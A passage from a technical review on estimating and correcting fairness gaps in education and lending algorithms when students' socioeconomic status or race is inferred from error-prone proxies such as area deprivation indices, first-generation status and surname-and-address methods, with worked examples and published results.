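Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are each group's share of pupils, Δ is the gap that the model predicts between the groups, and *R*² is the share of the variation in group membership that the pupils' data explain. In Eedi the shares are 0.26 and 0.74, Δ is 0.072 and *R*² is 0.017 for a simple linear model, so the extra error is about 0.058. That raises the typical error in predicting a pupil's recent share of correct answers from about 9 percentage points to about 26. The data barely predicted which pupils were disadvantaged, but removing that information greatly increased the error because the same data also showed how much each pupil knew.

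The pattern was the same for constructed and recorded groups, which suggests that it depends on the groups having different results, not on why those results differ. Researchers can therefore use constructed groups to test how an algorithm behaves, as with the Minnesota groups.

A school label based on students' results cannot measure a social gap. The ASSISTments study sorted schools this way and then found a gap in results, which was almost inevitable. It reduced the circularity by labelling schools from students' later answers and testing on the earlier ones. When a separate check also let the test students' outcomes influence the label, the gap grew from 6.2 to 8.8 points.

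The ASSISTments groups were also less useful for predicting what would happen in new schools. Hounzinhin and colleagues designed an audit that estimates how much prediction error removing a gap would add, before anyone uses the correction. It gives no estimate when the data are too weak. They ran it on five different divisions of each dataset. On Eedi it gave an estimate all five times, and the correction removed most of the gap for new classes in four of them. On ASSISTments it gave none, because there was no detectable link between students' answers and which group a new school belonged to. Applying the correction anyway raised the squared error of the predictions by an average of 0.021 on Eedi, but by 0.26 in one ASSISTments case, which is more than the total error of 0.25 from predicting a 50% chance for every answer.

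Disadvantage is recorded for only 34,386 pupils (29%) in the Eedi data, which weakens the result. These pupils had answered more questions than the others (a median of 116 against 81) but got fewer right (58% against 68%). Giving more weight to recorded pupils who resembled the unrecorded ones changed the gap only from 8.5 to 8.1 points. This weighting corrects for differences in accuracy, number of answers, age and gender, but bias would remain if schools recorded disadvantage more readily for some pupils for reasons outside the data.

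### First-generation status

Parental education avoids describing a student by their neighbours, but "first-generation" has several definitions. According to Common App's *New research* (2024), the number of first-generation applicants in 2022 ranged from 304,338 to 709,850 depending on the definition. The Hechinger Report gives approximate counts for three of these definitions. The shares below are out of the 1,188,251 applicants in the Common App study.

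| A student is first-generation if | Applicants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No parent attended college | About 300,000 | About 25% |
| No parent has a bachelor's degree (the federal definition) | About 450,000 | About 38% |
| At most one parent has a bachelor's degree | Over 700,000 | About 60% |

Times Higher Education reports that almost 11% of applicants, about 127,000 people, changed status depending solely on how much education a parent needed to have.

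These differences can appear within a single student's records. The Press Democrat describes a student at the University of California, Davis, whose mother had attended college but could not help him with his applications. The university counts students as first-generation unless a parent has a four-year degree. California's community colleges object that this treats shorter courses and certificates as if they were not college. A student like the one at Davis could therefore become first-generation by transferring from a community college to the university, even though his parents' education had not changed.

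UK universities often ask whether a student is "first in family", but this label is too broad to identify poverty. Jerrim reports that about two-thirds of recent graduates in England were first in family, meaning that neither parent had a degree. Of these, 40% had a parent in a higher managerial job and only 10% had been eligible for free school meals, compared with 2% of graduates who had a parent with a degree. First-in-family status would therefore have a sensitivity of about 91% but a precision of only 10% as a proxy for free school meal eligibility among graduates.

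#### Errors in what students report

Students may not know what their parents studied, and in a step-family it may be unclear whose education counts. Applicants also have a reason to lie if the answer could get them a lower grade offer, and universities have no official record to check it against. Jerrim therefore considers parental education suitable for choosing whom to invite to an outreach event but less suitable for admissions. He gives no figure for how often students answer wrongly, so an analyst should not assume the error is small.

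Many students who answer honestly don't know both parents' education. Common App reports that 12% of applicants in 2022 had limited information about at least one parent. If a student knows only that their mother has no degree, they count as first-generation under the federal definition only if the college assumes their father has no degree either. A college can keep this assumption visible by storing each parent's education separately, with "unknown" as a possible answer, and applying a definition only when it analyses the data. It can then repeat the analysis with another definition.

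### Combining weak indicators

An analyst can combine several weak proxies. Suppose a university flags applicants if either Acorn or the IMD marks them as disadvantaged. If the two measures' errors were unrelated, this rule would miss only 6% of poor children (24% of 27%), but it would flag 52% of other children. Requiring both measures to agree would flag only 9% of other children, but it would miss about 45% of poor children. Acorn and the IMD both depend on the same postcode, so their errors overlap, and combining them would have a smaller effect under either rule than these figures suggest.

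An index keeps more detail than a yes-or-no rule. The analyst first codes every indicator so that a higher number means more disadvantage, then standardises each one by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The index is a weighted sum of these standardised indicators. The weights can be equal or come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum with the most variation and so gives larger weights to indicators that rise and fall together.

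The UK's Institute for Fiscal Studies built such an index from free-meal eligibility, the IMD, Acorn and census data about the neighbourhood. In Jerrim's comparison, it missed 21% of poor children, fewer than any single area measure, but it also flagged 32% of children who were not poor. About 38% of the children it flagged were poor, no better than with Acorn or the IMD. Its correlation with low income (0.51) was below that of Acorn alone (0.56) and well below that of the number of years a child was eligible for free meals (0.68). One likely reason is that most of its items describe the same neighbourhood, so the method gives them much of the weight and gives less to the child's own free-meal record.

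The index was more useful for measuring gaps across the whole range of incomes. About 70% of the children had never been eligible for free meals, and an index can separate the middle-income children in this group from the rich ones, which the free-meal record cannot do. Jerrim (2020), in *Measuring socio-economic background using administrative data*, found that an index combining individual and area data gave robust estimates of how educational results differ by family income. In the lowest fifth of the institute's index, 34% of children gained five good GCSE grades, the same share as among poor children.

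A single score also does not show why a student received it. Suppose an index gives one point each for free meals, a deprived home area and first-generation status. A student from a poor family in a well-off area scores 1, and so does a student from a well-off family in a deprived area. This may not matter in a study of average grades, but a bursary office would want to tell the two students apart, so the separate items should stay in the file.

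Missing answers can also distort the score. If the index counts a blank as zero, students who skip the question on parental education will look better off than they are. In the 2025 SAT data, these students scored similarly to those whose parents had only a high-school diploma, so many of them probably should have received the point.

The weights in an index need the same caution as the ASSISTments groups. If an analyst chooses the weights that best predict grades, the index will partly measure expected grades, and part of the grade gap between its high and low scorers will result from that choice. Equal weights, or weights fitted to family income in a sample where income is known, avoid this.

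## Measuring gaps between groups when some labels are wrong

Analysts usually label students as low-income to compare their results with those of other students. Wrong labels can shrink, widen or even reverse the measured gap, depending on which students the proxy mislabels.

For example, an invented college has 1,000 students, 250 of them low-income. A proxy labels 300 students low-income, but only 120 of them are, so its sensitivity is 48% (120 of 250) and its precision is 40% (120 of 300). It misses the other 130 low-income students, who make up 18.6% of the 700 students without the label. The graduation rate is 60% for low-income students and 80% for the rest, so the true gap is 20 percentage points. The analyst can see only who has the label and who graduated.

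### Errors unrelated to graduation

In the simplest case, the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to graduation. Whether or not they are labelled, 60% of low-income students and 80% of other students graduate. Low-income students make up 40% of the labelled group, so its graduation rate is 0.40 × 60 + 0.60 × 80 = 72%. They make up 18.6% of the unlabelled group, so its rate is 0.186 × 60 + 0.814 × 80 = 76.3%. The analyst measures a gap of 4.3 points, about a fifth of the true gap of 20 points.

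The general formula follows from the same sums. Let *P* be the precision, *M* the low-income share of the unlabelled students, *L* the graduation rate of low-income students and *H* the rate of the others. Then:

labelled students' rate = *PL* + (1 − *P*)*H* = *H* − *P*(*H* − *L*)

unlabelled students' rate = *ML* + (1 − *M*)*H* = *H* − *M*(*H* − *L*)

Subtracting the first from the second gives:

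measured gap = (*P* − *M*)(*H* − *L*)

In the example, the measured gap is (0.40 − 0.186) × 20 = 4.3 points. The measured gap equals the true gap when the proxy is perfect (*P* = 1 and *M* = 0) and is zero when labels are assigned at random (*P* = *M*).

Jerrim's figures for English children give a multiplier, *P* − *M*, of about 0.41 for years of free-meal eligibility, 0.29 for the Index of Multiple Deprivation and 0.08 for POLAR. If POLAR's errors were unrelated to results, a study using it would measure a true gap of 20 points as less than 2.

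Epidemiologists call such errors "non-differential misclassification". According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, they tend to make an effect look smaller, with some exceptions. One exception can arise with three or more groups. If a proxy puts some of the poorest students in the middle-income group, that group's graduation rate falls, and its gap with the richest group looks larger than it is.

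### Errors related to graduation

A label based on how many credits a student transfers, as in the transfer-credit groups, partly reflects prior achievement, so labelled students may be less likely to graduate than unlabelled students from equally poor families. The second version of the example in the table below shows this.

The third version shows the opposite. The label goes to students who applied to a hardship fund, and well-organised students are more likely both to apply and to graduate. All three versions have the same sensitivity, precision and true gap.

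| Graduation rate | 1. Errors unrelated to graduation | 2. Label reflects weak preparation | 3. Label requires an application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income, labelled (120) | 60% | 43.75% | 70% |
| Low-income, not labelled (130) | 60% | 75% | 50.8% |
| Others, labelled (180) | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| Others, not labelled (570) | 80% | 84.7% | 78.4% |
| All labelled students (300) | 72% | 56.5% | 79% |
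| All unlabelled students (700) | 76.3% | 82.9% | 73.3% |
| **True gap** | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| **Measured gap** | 4.3 points | 26.4 points | −5.7 points |

In the second version, the proxy labels as low-income 67.5% of the low-income students who do not graduate and 35% of those who do. It also wrongly labels as low-income 42% of the better-off students who do not graduate and 19.5% of those who do. The measured gap therefore combines a difference in income with a difference in preparation. In the third version, an analyst would conclude that low-income students do slightly better than the rest.

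An analyst therefore cannot assume the direction of the bias. The true gap may be smaller than a measured gap of 26 points, and a gap may exist even when the analyst finds none.

With SES, a proxy's errors are also likely to be related to outcomes because income is continuous. The students a proxy mislabels will often be close to the income cutoff. If graduation rates rise steadily with income, mislabeled better-off students will graduate at lower rates than other better-off students, and mislabeled low-income students will graduate at higher rates than other low-income students. Both differences make the measured gap wider than the formula predicts, though it may still be smaller than the true gap.

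### Labels and probabilities

Many proxies start out as a probability, such as a 40% chance that a student is low-income. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) analysed two ways of measuring a gap from such probabilities. A thresholded estimate assigns a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it passes a cut-off of at least 50%, and drops anyone who passes the cut-off for neither group. A weighted estimate counts each person partly in both groups, so a student with a 40% chance of being low-income counts as 0.4 of a low-income student and 0.6 of a student who is not low-income.

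Wrong labels can exaggerate the gap between groups, as in this example about race and loans. Suppose 100 people live in a rich neighbourhood and 100 in a poor one, and a lender approves everyone in the first and nobody in the second. The advantaged racial group makes up 70 of the rich neighbourhood's residents and 30 of the poor one's, and the disadvantaged group makes up the rest. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who labels everyone by the majority race of their neighbourhood measures a gap of 100 points, because the neighbourhood determines both the label and the loan.

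In a second example, the lender slightly favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood but still approves far more people in the rich one. The true gap is 10 points, but the measured gap is 46. An education analyst could make the same mistake by using home area as a proxy for family income when the outcome depends on the area itself, for instance because of its schools.

Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million real mortgage applications with the applicants' race on record. They predicted race from the make-up of each applicant's census tract. Thresholded estimates exaggerated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighted estimates understated them. Raising the cut-off for thresholded estimates from 50% to 90% increased the exaggeration and raised the share of applicants left without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The 50% cut-off did better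 only because two opposite biases partly cancelled out, so it would not necessarily do better on other data.

The weighted estimate is biased only when average outcomes differ by true group among people with the same proxy values. In all three versions of the invented college, graduation rates differ by income among students with the same label status, so the weighted estimate is too low each time, at 1.0, 6.3 and −1.4 points. In the first version, it is further from the truth than the estimate from the simple labels.

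The weighted estimate is better suited to auditing a system's predictions than to measuring graduation gaps. Suppose an early warning system uses only first-term grades and credits, and an analyst knows the share of low-income students at every combination of the two. The weighted estimate of the gap in flagging rates is then unbiased, because students with the same grades and credits always get the same prediction, whatever their income. The estimated gap in error rates can still be biased, because errors also depend on whether students actually graduate, which depends on more than grades and credits.

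### BISG, the surname-and-address method for race

Most research on these errors concerns race in the United States, where lenders generally may not ask applicants their race except for mortgages. The standard proxy is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census data:

probability of race given surname and area ∝ (share of that race among people with the surname) × (share of all people of that race who live in the area)

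Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and that an area contains 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate in the area gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so someone in the area with that surname has a 1.2/1.8 = 67% chance of being Black. The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption can fail, for example when relatives who share a surname live near each other.

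BISG began in health research and later supported a $98 million penalty against a major US car-loan company. Chen and colleagues describe the case as controversial, partly because of evidence that the method exaggerates gaps. It can also badly understate them. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race Is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) tested BISG on voters in North Carolina, who report their own race when they register. The true gap between Black and White voters in registration as Democrats was 54.6 points, but the most popular way of estimating it with BISG gave 24.1.

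McCartan and colleagues raised the estimate to 48.5 points by assuming instead that surname doesn't help predict the outcome once race, area and other recorded traits are known. This resembles the first version of the college example, where the label doesn't help predict graduation once income is known. Dividing the measured gap of 4.3 points by the multiplier of 0.214 then recovers the true gap of 20 points. In the second version, the same division gives 123 points, an impossible result that would at least show the analyst that the assumption is wrong.

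#### Regression audits in 2026

Auditors often use regression to compare groups after adjusting for other differences between them, such as age. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) examined how using proxy race affects the results. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters with the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age, gender and postcode. Their proxy was a version of BISG that also uses first names. Of the people it labelled Black, 74% were Black, and it correctly labelled 65% of Black voters.

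The table shows how much more each group paid per month than White drivers, before any adjustment. The middle column shows the gaps that would result if the wrong labels only mixed the groups' average premiums, as in the formula above.

| Group | Recorded race | Mixing alone | Proxy race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
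| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

Mixing people between groups would by itself shrink every gap, because many of the people wrongly placed in minority groups are White and White drivers pay the least. But the actual proxy overstated the gap for Black drivers by more than a quarter and understated the gaps for Asian and Hispanic drivers. After adjusting for age, gender and the postcode's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black drivers was still larger by proxy ($2.27) than by recorded race ($1.74).

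Xin and colleagues found that the proxy made more errors in postcodes where one race predominated, and that its errors were still related to premiums after they accounted for this. Such a link was more likely in their data because the premiums differed only by postcode, age and gender, and postcode also helped determine the label. Gaps between groups might be less exaggerated with individual premiums, which reflect each person's driving record and car.

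#### What carries over to socioeconomic status

The mixing formula applies to any group label, and Xin and colleagues say their argument extends to other protected attributes. The warning about place also applies to SES, since analysts often infer income from an address. Adjusting for other variables will not reliably remove the error in that case either.

The surname half of BISG has no close equivalent for socioeconomic status, because the US census tables it relies on list the racial make-up of each surname, not the incomes of families with that name. McCartan and colleagues' correction is also hard to apply here, because it needs a proxy that is related to the outcome only through socioeconomic status. Proxies such as transfer credits and part-time enrolment directly affect how soon a student can graduate, and living in a poor neighbourhood may affect schooling regardless of family income.

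SES proxies are also usually weaker. In the mortgage data, 93.5% of applicants lived in tracts where one racial group passed the 50% cut-off. In Jerrim's study, only about 38% of the children flagged by the best area measures were poor. An analyst using such a measure with a 50% cut-off might label hardly anyone low-income. A lower cut-off labels more people low-income, but most of those labels will be wrong.

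### When income and outcomes are in separate files

If the financial-aid office supplies only a table of income by proxy group, the analyst has one dataset with proxies and outcomes and another with proxies and incomes, but cannot link them. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved that such data generally cannot determine the gap, however many people they cover, unless the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the outcome. They also derived the exact limits of the range of gaps consistent with the data.

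The second version of the college example shows how the limits work. About 170 of the 300 labelled students graduated, and 120 of the 300 are low-income. The two datasets don't show how these groups overlap, so anywhere from none to all of the 120 could have graduated. Of the 700 unlabelled students, about 580 graduated and 120 did not. Since 130 of the 700 are low-income, at least about 10 of them must have graduated, and all 130 may have.

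At one extreme, about 4% of low-income students graduated, compared with almost 99% of the others, a gap of 94 points. At the other extreme, every low-income student graduated and only two-thirds of the others did, so low-income students were 33 points ahead. The proxy hardly narrows the range, which without it would run from 33 points in low-income students' favour to 100 points against them.

If a much better proxy had a sensitivity and precision of 90%, and its errors happened to be unrelated to graduation, the range would be 4 to 31 points. The analyst could then say, without assuming anything about the errors, that low-income students graduate less often.

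Ranges from real data can also be wide. Kallus and colleagues applied the method to 14,903 mortgage applications, using the applicant's county, income or both as proxies for race. Every range for the gap between one race and the rest included both the true gap and zero. Assuming that people with similar incomes have similar outcomes within each racial group narrowed the income-based ranges only slightly. In a second study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race closely and the ranges were narrow.

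The method requires the low-income share for each proxy value to be the same in both datasets, so the aid office's table must cover the same kinds of students as the outcome file.

### Estimating errors from three weak proxies

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, proposed a way to correct a measured gap when nobody's true group is known. The method requires three proxies and estimates their error rates from how often they agree.

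In the simplest case, three yes-or-no proxies have the same error rates. The shares of students with zero, one, two and three low-income labels must add up to 100%, so three of the four shares are independent. The analyst can use them to solve for three unknowns: the true low-income share, the sensitivity, and the rate at which the proxies wrongly label other students as low-income. These values can then be used to correct the gap. Two proxies would not be enough because they provide only two independent shares.

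The method makes two main assumptions. Each proxy must do better than chance, which is usually easy to satisfy. The proxies must also make independent errors, so that one proxy's mistake does not make another's more likely, both among low-income students and among other students.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, using three programs that predict race from names with an average accuracy of 69%. Across seven prediction models, the uncorrected gap in selection rates was wrong by 41–51% of its true size. Correcting it with one set of error rates for everyone reduced this error to 11–31%, while the weighted estimate increased it to 58–67%. Estimating the error rates separately for each predicted outcome, which is necessary if errors depend on the outcome, left larger errors of 15–45%. They suggest that the independence assumption may not have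 held within these smaller groups.

In a second test, on photographs of faces, the researchers added random errors to the labels so that the assumption would hold. When the proxies were only 58% accurate, the correction cut the error in the gap from 78% to between 9% and 20%. But correcting a fairly good proxy can make the result worse. When the proxies were 82% accurate, the version with one set of error rates raised the error from 7% to 21%.

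The main obstacle for SES is finding proxies whose errors are independent. Proxies based on where a student lives, such as Acorn and the IMD, will often mislabel the same student. The method would then tend to treat students from poor areas as the low-income group. Proxies from different sources, such as parental education, meal records and home area, would be safer but still not fully independent, because the very poorest students are more likely than other low-income students to be labelled low-income by all three.

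The paper suggests using statistical tests as a rough check for independence. These tests cannot show whether the proxies' errors are independent, because two good proxies for the same trait will be correlated either way.

### Correcting the gap with a validation sample

The most direct solution is a validation sample, a subset of students for whom the analyst knows both the proxy and the true income. The analyst can use it as follows:

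1. Divide all students into four cells by label and outcome, and draw students at random from each.
2. Find the share of low-income students in each cell of the sample.
3. Multiply each share by the number of students in that cell of the full dataset, then calculate the gap from the results.
4. Report the corrected gap with a range.

The table applies these steps to the second version of the example, assuming for now that the sample gives exactly the right shares. Some counts end in .5 because they are averages.

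| Cell | All students | Low-income share in the sample | Estimated low-income students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, graduated | 169.5 | 31.0% | 52.5 |
| Labelled, did not graduate | 130.5 | 51.7% | 67.5 |
| Not labelled, graduated | 580.5 | 16.8% | 97.5 |
| Not labelled, did not graduate | 119.5 | 27.2% | 32.5 |

The estimates add up to 250 low-income students, of whom 150 (60%) graduated. Of the other 750 students, 600 (80%) graduated, so the corrected gap is 20 points, which matches the true gap. An analyst who ignored outcomes when estimating the errors would know only the overall precision of 40% and the missed share of 18.6%. Correcting the measured gap with those two figures would give 123 points, which is impossible.

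The sample must be random within each cell. Students who filled in an aid form or answered a voluntary survey are easier to find, but the proxy may work differently for them. If the poorest students are the least likely to respond, the corrected gap will be biased.

#### How many students the sample needs

Small samples leave a wide margin of error. The next table gives 95% margins for a large university with the same percentages as the second version, assuming each cell makes up the same share of the sample as it does of all students. The middle column gives the margins for comparing the graduation rates of low-income and other students without the proxy, in a random sample of the same size.

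| Students in the sample | Gap from the sample alone | Gap corrected with the full data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 ± 21 points | 20 ± 20 points |
| 200 | 20 ± 15 points | 20 ± 14 points |
| 500 | 20 ± 9.5 points | 20 ± 9.1 points |
| 1,000 | 20 ± 6.7 points | 20 ± 6.5 points |

With a sample of 100 students, the analyst can barely tell whether there is a gap. The proxy adds almost nothing at any sample size because it gives little information about the students outside the sample, so the analyst might as well report the gap from the sample alone. A proxy with 90% sensitivity and precision, and errors unrelated to graduation, would roughly halve the margin of error, to 7 points with 200 students.

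Individual error rates are even less certain, because each depends on only part of the sample. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* gives the variance of an estimated sensitivity *s* as *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*, where *m* is the number of people in the sample who truly have the trait and had the outcome in question. A random sample of 200 students would include only about 20 low-income students who did not graduate, so the sensitivity of 67.5% among them would have a margin of about 21 points. If the analyst divides students into strata, such as entry years, the paper recommends combining the strata's validation samples when their error rates are similar. But with so few students, the true rates could be very different even if the estimates look similar.

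Borrowing error rates from another university avoids the cost of a sample but is risky, because a small error in a borrowed rate can change the result a lot. In the second version, the proxy labels 22.6% of all graduates as low-income, including 35% of those who are low-income and 19.5% of the others. These figures imply that 20% of graduates are low-income, since (22.6 − 19.5)/(35 − 19.5) = 0.20. If the borrowed rate for the others were 21%, the estimated share would fall to 11%, and the corrected gap would be 35 points even if every other figure were correct.

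#### Using a small sample to set limits

Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, found a way to ask less of the sample. It uses the sample to check two directions:

- whether low-income students graduate less often than others with the same proxy probability
- whether, among students in the same true income group, those whom the proxy rates as more likely to be low-income graduate less often

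If both are true, the actual gap lies between two figures that the analyst can calculate from the full dataset. The lower figure is the weighted estimate. The upper figure comes from a regression of the outcome on the proxy probability. For a single yes-or-no label, the upper figure equals the measured gap divided by *P* − *M*.

In the second version of the example, the limits are 6.3 and 123 points. The upper limit is useless, but the lower one is above zero, so low-income students must graduate less often. That could not be concluded from the two unlinked datasets. Stronger proxies give narrower limits. On voter data with BISG probabilities, Elzayn and colleagues obtained ranges up to 5.5 times narrower than earlier methods did. The sample must still be large enough to establish the two directions. A random sample of 200 students from the invented college would include only about 24 labelled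 low-income students and 36 labelled others.

#### Reporting a range

The margins in the sample-size table account only for random sampling error, but the aid office's income records may also be wrong, and the sample may come from an earlier year. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* shows how to include uncertainty about error rates. The study compared people's descriptions of their diets with 24-hour diet records. It gave each error rate a spread of plausible values and corrected its results under three scenarios, one in which errors were unrelated to health and two in which they were related. An education analyst can similarly repeat the correction thousands of times with different plausible error rates, discard impossible results, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

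The analyst should publish the uncorrected gap and the assumptions alongside this range. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) argues that readers also need a baseline, because an audit's results vary somewhat even when no labels are missing. An analyst can estimate this variation by repeating the audit on random resamples of students whose incomes are known. If the gap moves by 5 points between resamples, a 3-point change after switching proxies is weak evidence that the proxies differ.

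## Adjusting an algorithm to be fair across proxy groups

An analyst who finds a gap between groups may want to adjust the algorithm to close it. If the groups come from a proxy, the adjustment is based on students' proxy labels, and low-income students may gain much less than one would expect from the measured reduction in the gap.

### Three places to adjust

An adjustment can act on the training data, the training objective or the final scores. A common way to adjust the data is reweighing, which makes some past students count for more than others. The weight of each graduate in a group is:

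weight = (students in the group × all graduates) / (all students × graduates in the group)

In the second version of the previous section's invented college, the proxy labels 300 of 1,000 students low-income and is more likely to label non-graduates than graduates. If the label were unrelated to graduation, 225 labelled students would graduate. Only about 170 do, so reweighting counts each of them as 1.33 graduates and each unlabelled graduate as 0.90. But 69% of the labelled graduates are better-off students, and 65% of the low-income graduates have no label and so count for less. Overall, low-income graduates count for 5% more than before, compared with 25% more if the reweighting used true incomes.

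The second option changes the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

A larger λ gives a smaller gap but usually lowers accuracy. The model needs group labels during training but not necessarily afterwards. With proxy labels, training narrows the gap between students the proxy flags and those it doesn't, in whatever way reduces accuracy least, and this may not involve the low-income students at all.

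The third option changes the model's output rather than the model itself, for example by lowering the cut-off for one group. FaiREO takes this approach with recommendation lists. Colleges that buy their software often have no other option. Many of these methods need a group label for every new student, so a wrong label directly changes that student's result.

An adjustment designed for true groups can also fail when it uses guessed ones. A second counterexample in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* has two groups of equal size, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0.5 to 1 in group B. When the adjustment uses each person's true group, half of each group gets an adjusted score above 0.625. If it instead uses each person's most probable group, which is correct for 75% of people, that share stays at half in group B but falls to a quarter in group A.

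### Equal proxy groups, unequal true groups

Suppose the same college selects students for an honours programme by predicted grades. Of its 300 labelled students, 120 are low-income. At first the college selects 30% of labelled students and 40% of the others, so it lowers the cut-off for labelled students until it has selected 30 more.

| Students selected | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled low-income | 90 of 300 (30%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
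| Not labelled | 280 of 700 (40%) | 280 of 700 (40%) |
| Truly low-income | 50 of 250 (20%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |
| Truly better-off | 320 of 750 (43%) | 350 of 750 (47%) |

The gap between the proxy groups has disappeared, but the true gap has grown from 23 to 27 percentage points, because all 30 extra places went to mislabelled better-off students. This is an extreme case, but a lower cut-off admits the students who were just below the old one, so mislabelled better-off students will get most of the extra places if they tend to have higher predicted grades than the low-income students.

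Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, proved a limit on how far a true group's selection rate can differ from the overall rate when selection rates are equal across proxy groups. If the proxy group is the same size as the true group, the difference can be no larger than the share of the true group's members whom the proxy mislabels. A proxy that misses 10% of low-income students could leave their selection rate as much as 10 percentage points below the overall rate. For a proxy that misses half of them, the limit is 50 points, which rules out very little.

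Their example of a proxy for socioeconomic status gives everyone in a ZIP code the label of its most common group, and census data show how often that label is wrong. Like the 50% cut-off in the previous section, this rule might label hardly anyone low-income, and the proxy group would then be too small for the limit to apply.

### Training with a predicted attribute

When outcomes and the protected attribute are in separate datasets, an analyst can train a model to predict the attribute in the dataset that has it, then use the model's predictions as group labels in the dataset with outcomes. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2023) tested this on five datasets. It kept the attribute for 20% of each dataset, hid it for the rest, and checked the finished models against the true attribute.

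The table shows their results for Adult, a US census dataset used to predict high incomes, and COMPAS, the dataset of criminal defendants. The gap is the difference in selection rates between the true groups, in percentage points. All the adjusted models used a fairness constraint during training.

| Labels used in the adjustment | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
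| None (no adjustment) | 85.1% | 17.1 | 68.1% | 28.5 |
| True attribute | 82.9% | 0.5 | 63.4% | 3.2 |
| Predicted attribute | 82.9% | 0.9 | 63.4% | 4.9 |
| Predicted attribute, confident predictions only | 83.0% | 0.7 | 67.6% | 8.5 |

Predicted labels removed most of the gap in both datasets, although they were correct for only 85% of people in Adult and 72% in COMPAS. They did less well on equal opportunity in COMPAS, leaving a gap of 9.9 points, compared with 3.9 with the true attribute.

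In the last row, the researchers trained the final model only on people whose attribute the first model had predicted with confidence. In the COMPAS data, this recovered most of the lost accuracy but left a larger gap in selection rates. Kenfack and colleagues found that predictions could be less certain on average for under-represented groups, though these groups remained in the data. In a college, this method could drop the students who most need protection, possibly including low-income students whose records look like those of richer classmates.

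These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable because, in each dataset, the predictor was trained and used on people from the same population. A predictor trained at one university and used at another would not have this advantage.

### Guarding against a stated level of error

Wang, Guo and colleagues developed two methods designed to protect the true groups even when some labels are wrong. In the first, the analyst states the largest share of each true group that the proxy could have mislabelled, then trains the model to be fair for every possible group that differs from the labelled one by no more than that share. The second method needs a table of how often each label corresponds to each true group, which could come from a financial-aid office. The model must then be fair under every assignment of students to groups consistent with the table.

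The researchers tested both methods on the Adult dataset, with three racial groups, and on 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, with three groups by level of education. They randomly changed between 10% and 50% of the group labels. Ordinary training on these labels became less fair to the true groups as the errors increased. On average, both new methods met the fairness requirement at every level of error, but they predicted less accurately than ordinary training. The first method was usually less accurate than the second because it guards against a wider range of possible groups.

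Wang, Guo and colleagues also found that ordinary training failed in a way that an analyst without the true labels would not have noticed. The resulting model's accuracy was close to that of a model trained on the true groups, and it satisfied the fairness requirement for the labelled groups.

Methods with these guarantees do not always perform best in practice. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) compared 14 algorithms on four datasets while adding errors to people's recorded sex. Four algorithms performed consistently well: two that assume the labels are correct, one of the three designed to handle wrong labels, and one that uses no group labels. The best algorithm varied between datasets.

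Some methods cover more than two groups. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) handles several attributes with multiple categories and allows for errors in both training data and future data. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) reports that its method had the lowest unfairness of those compared on face images in four racial groups. It also includes tests of training directly on labels predicted by an image model, and notes that this does not guarantee fairness when the labels are wrong.

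The main difficulty for SES is that proxy errors are large. An analyst whose proxy misses half of low-income students must set the first method to guard against an error of at least 50%. A model can satisfy a requirement that strict by treating everyone alike. In Wang, Guo and colleagues' tests, a model that predicted "no" for every person also satisfied the fairness requirement.

### When adjustment with a proxy still helps

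An adjustment helps low-income students if enough of its benefit reaches them. If the college had drawn its 30 extra honours students at random from the labelled students it had turned down, about 14 would have been low-income, and the true gap would have fallen from 23 to 19 points. That would have been an improvement, even though equal rates for the proxy groups would suggest that no gap remained.

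Wang, Guo and colleagues cite a proof by Awasthi and others that adjusting final predictions with wrong group labels does not make them less fair than leaving them alone, provided that certain independence conditions hold. They also cite a result that, with two groups, the analyst can limit the true gap just by setting a stricter limit on the gap between the labelled groups. If label errors are unrelated to the algorithm's decisions, the multiplier from the previous section can be used to calculate the stricter limit. With a multiplier of 0.214, keeping the true gap to at most 5 points requires a measured gap of at most 1.1.

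Using a separate cut-off for labelled students can make the label's errors related to the decisions, because two students with the same income and the same score can then get different results if only one of them has the label. An adjustment made during training avoids this problem if the finished model does not use the label or anything that determines it.

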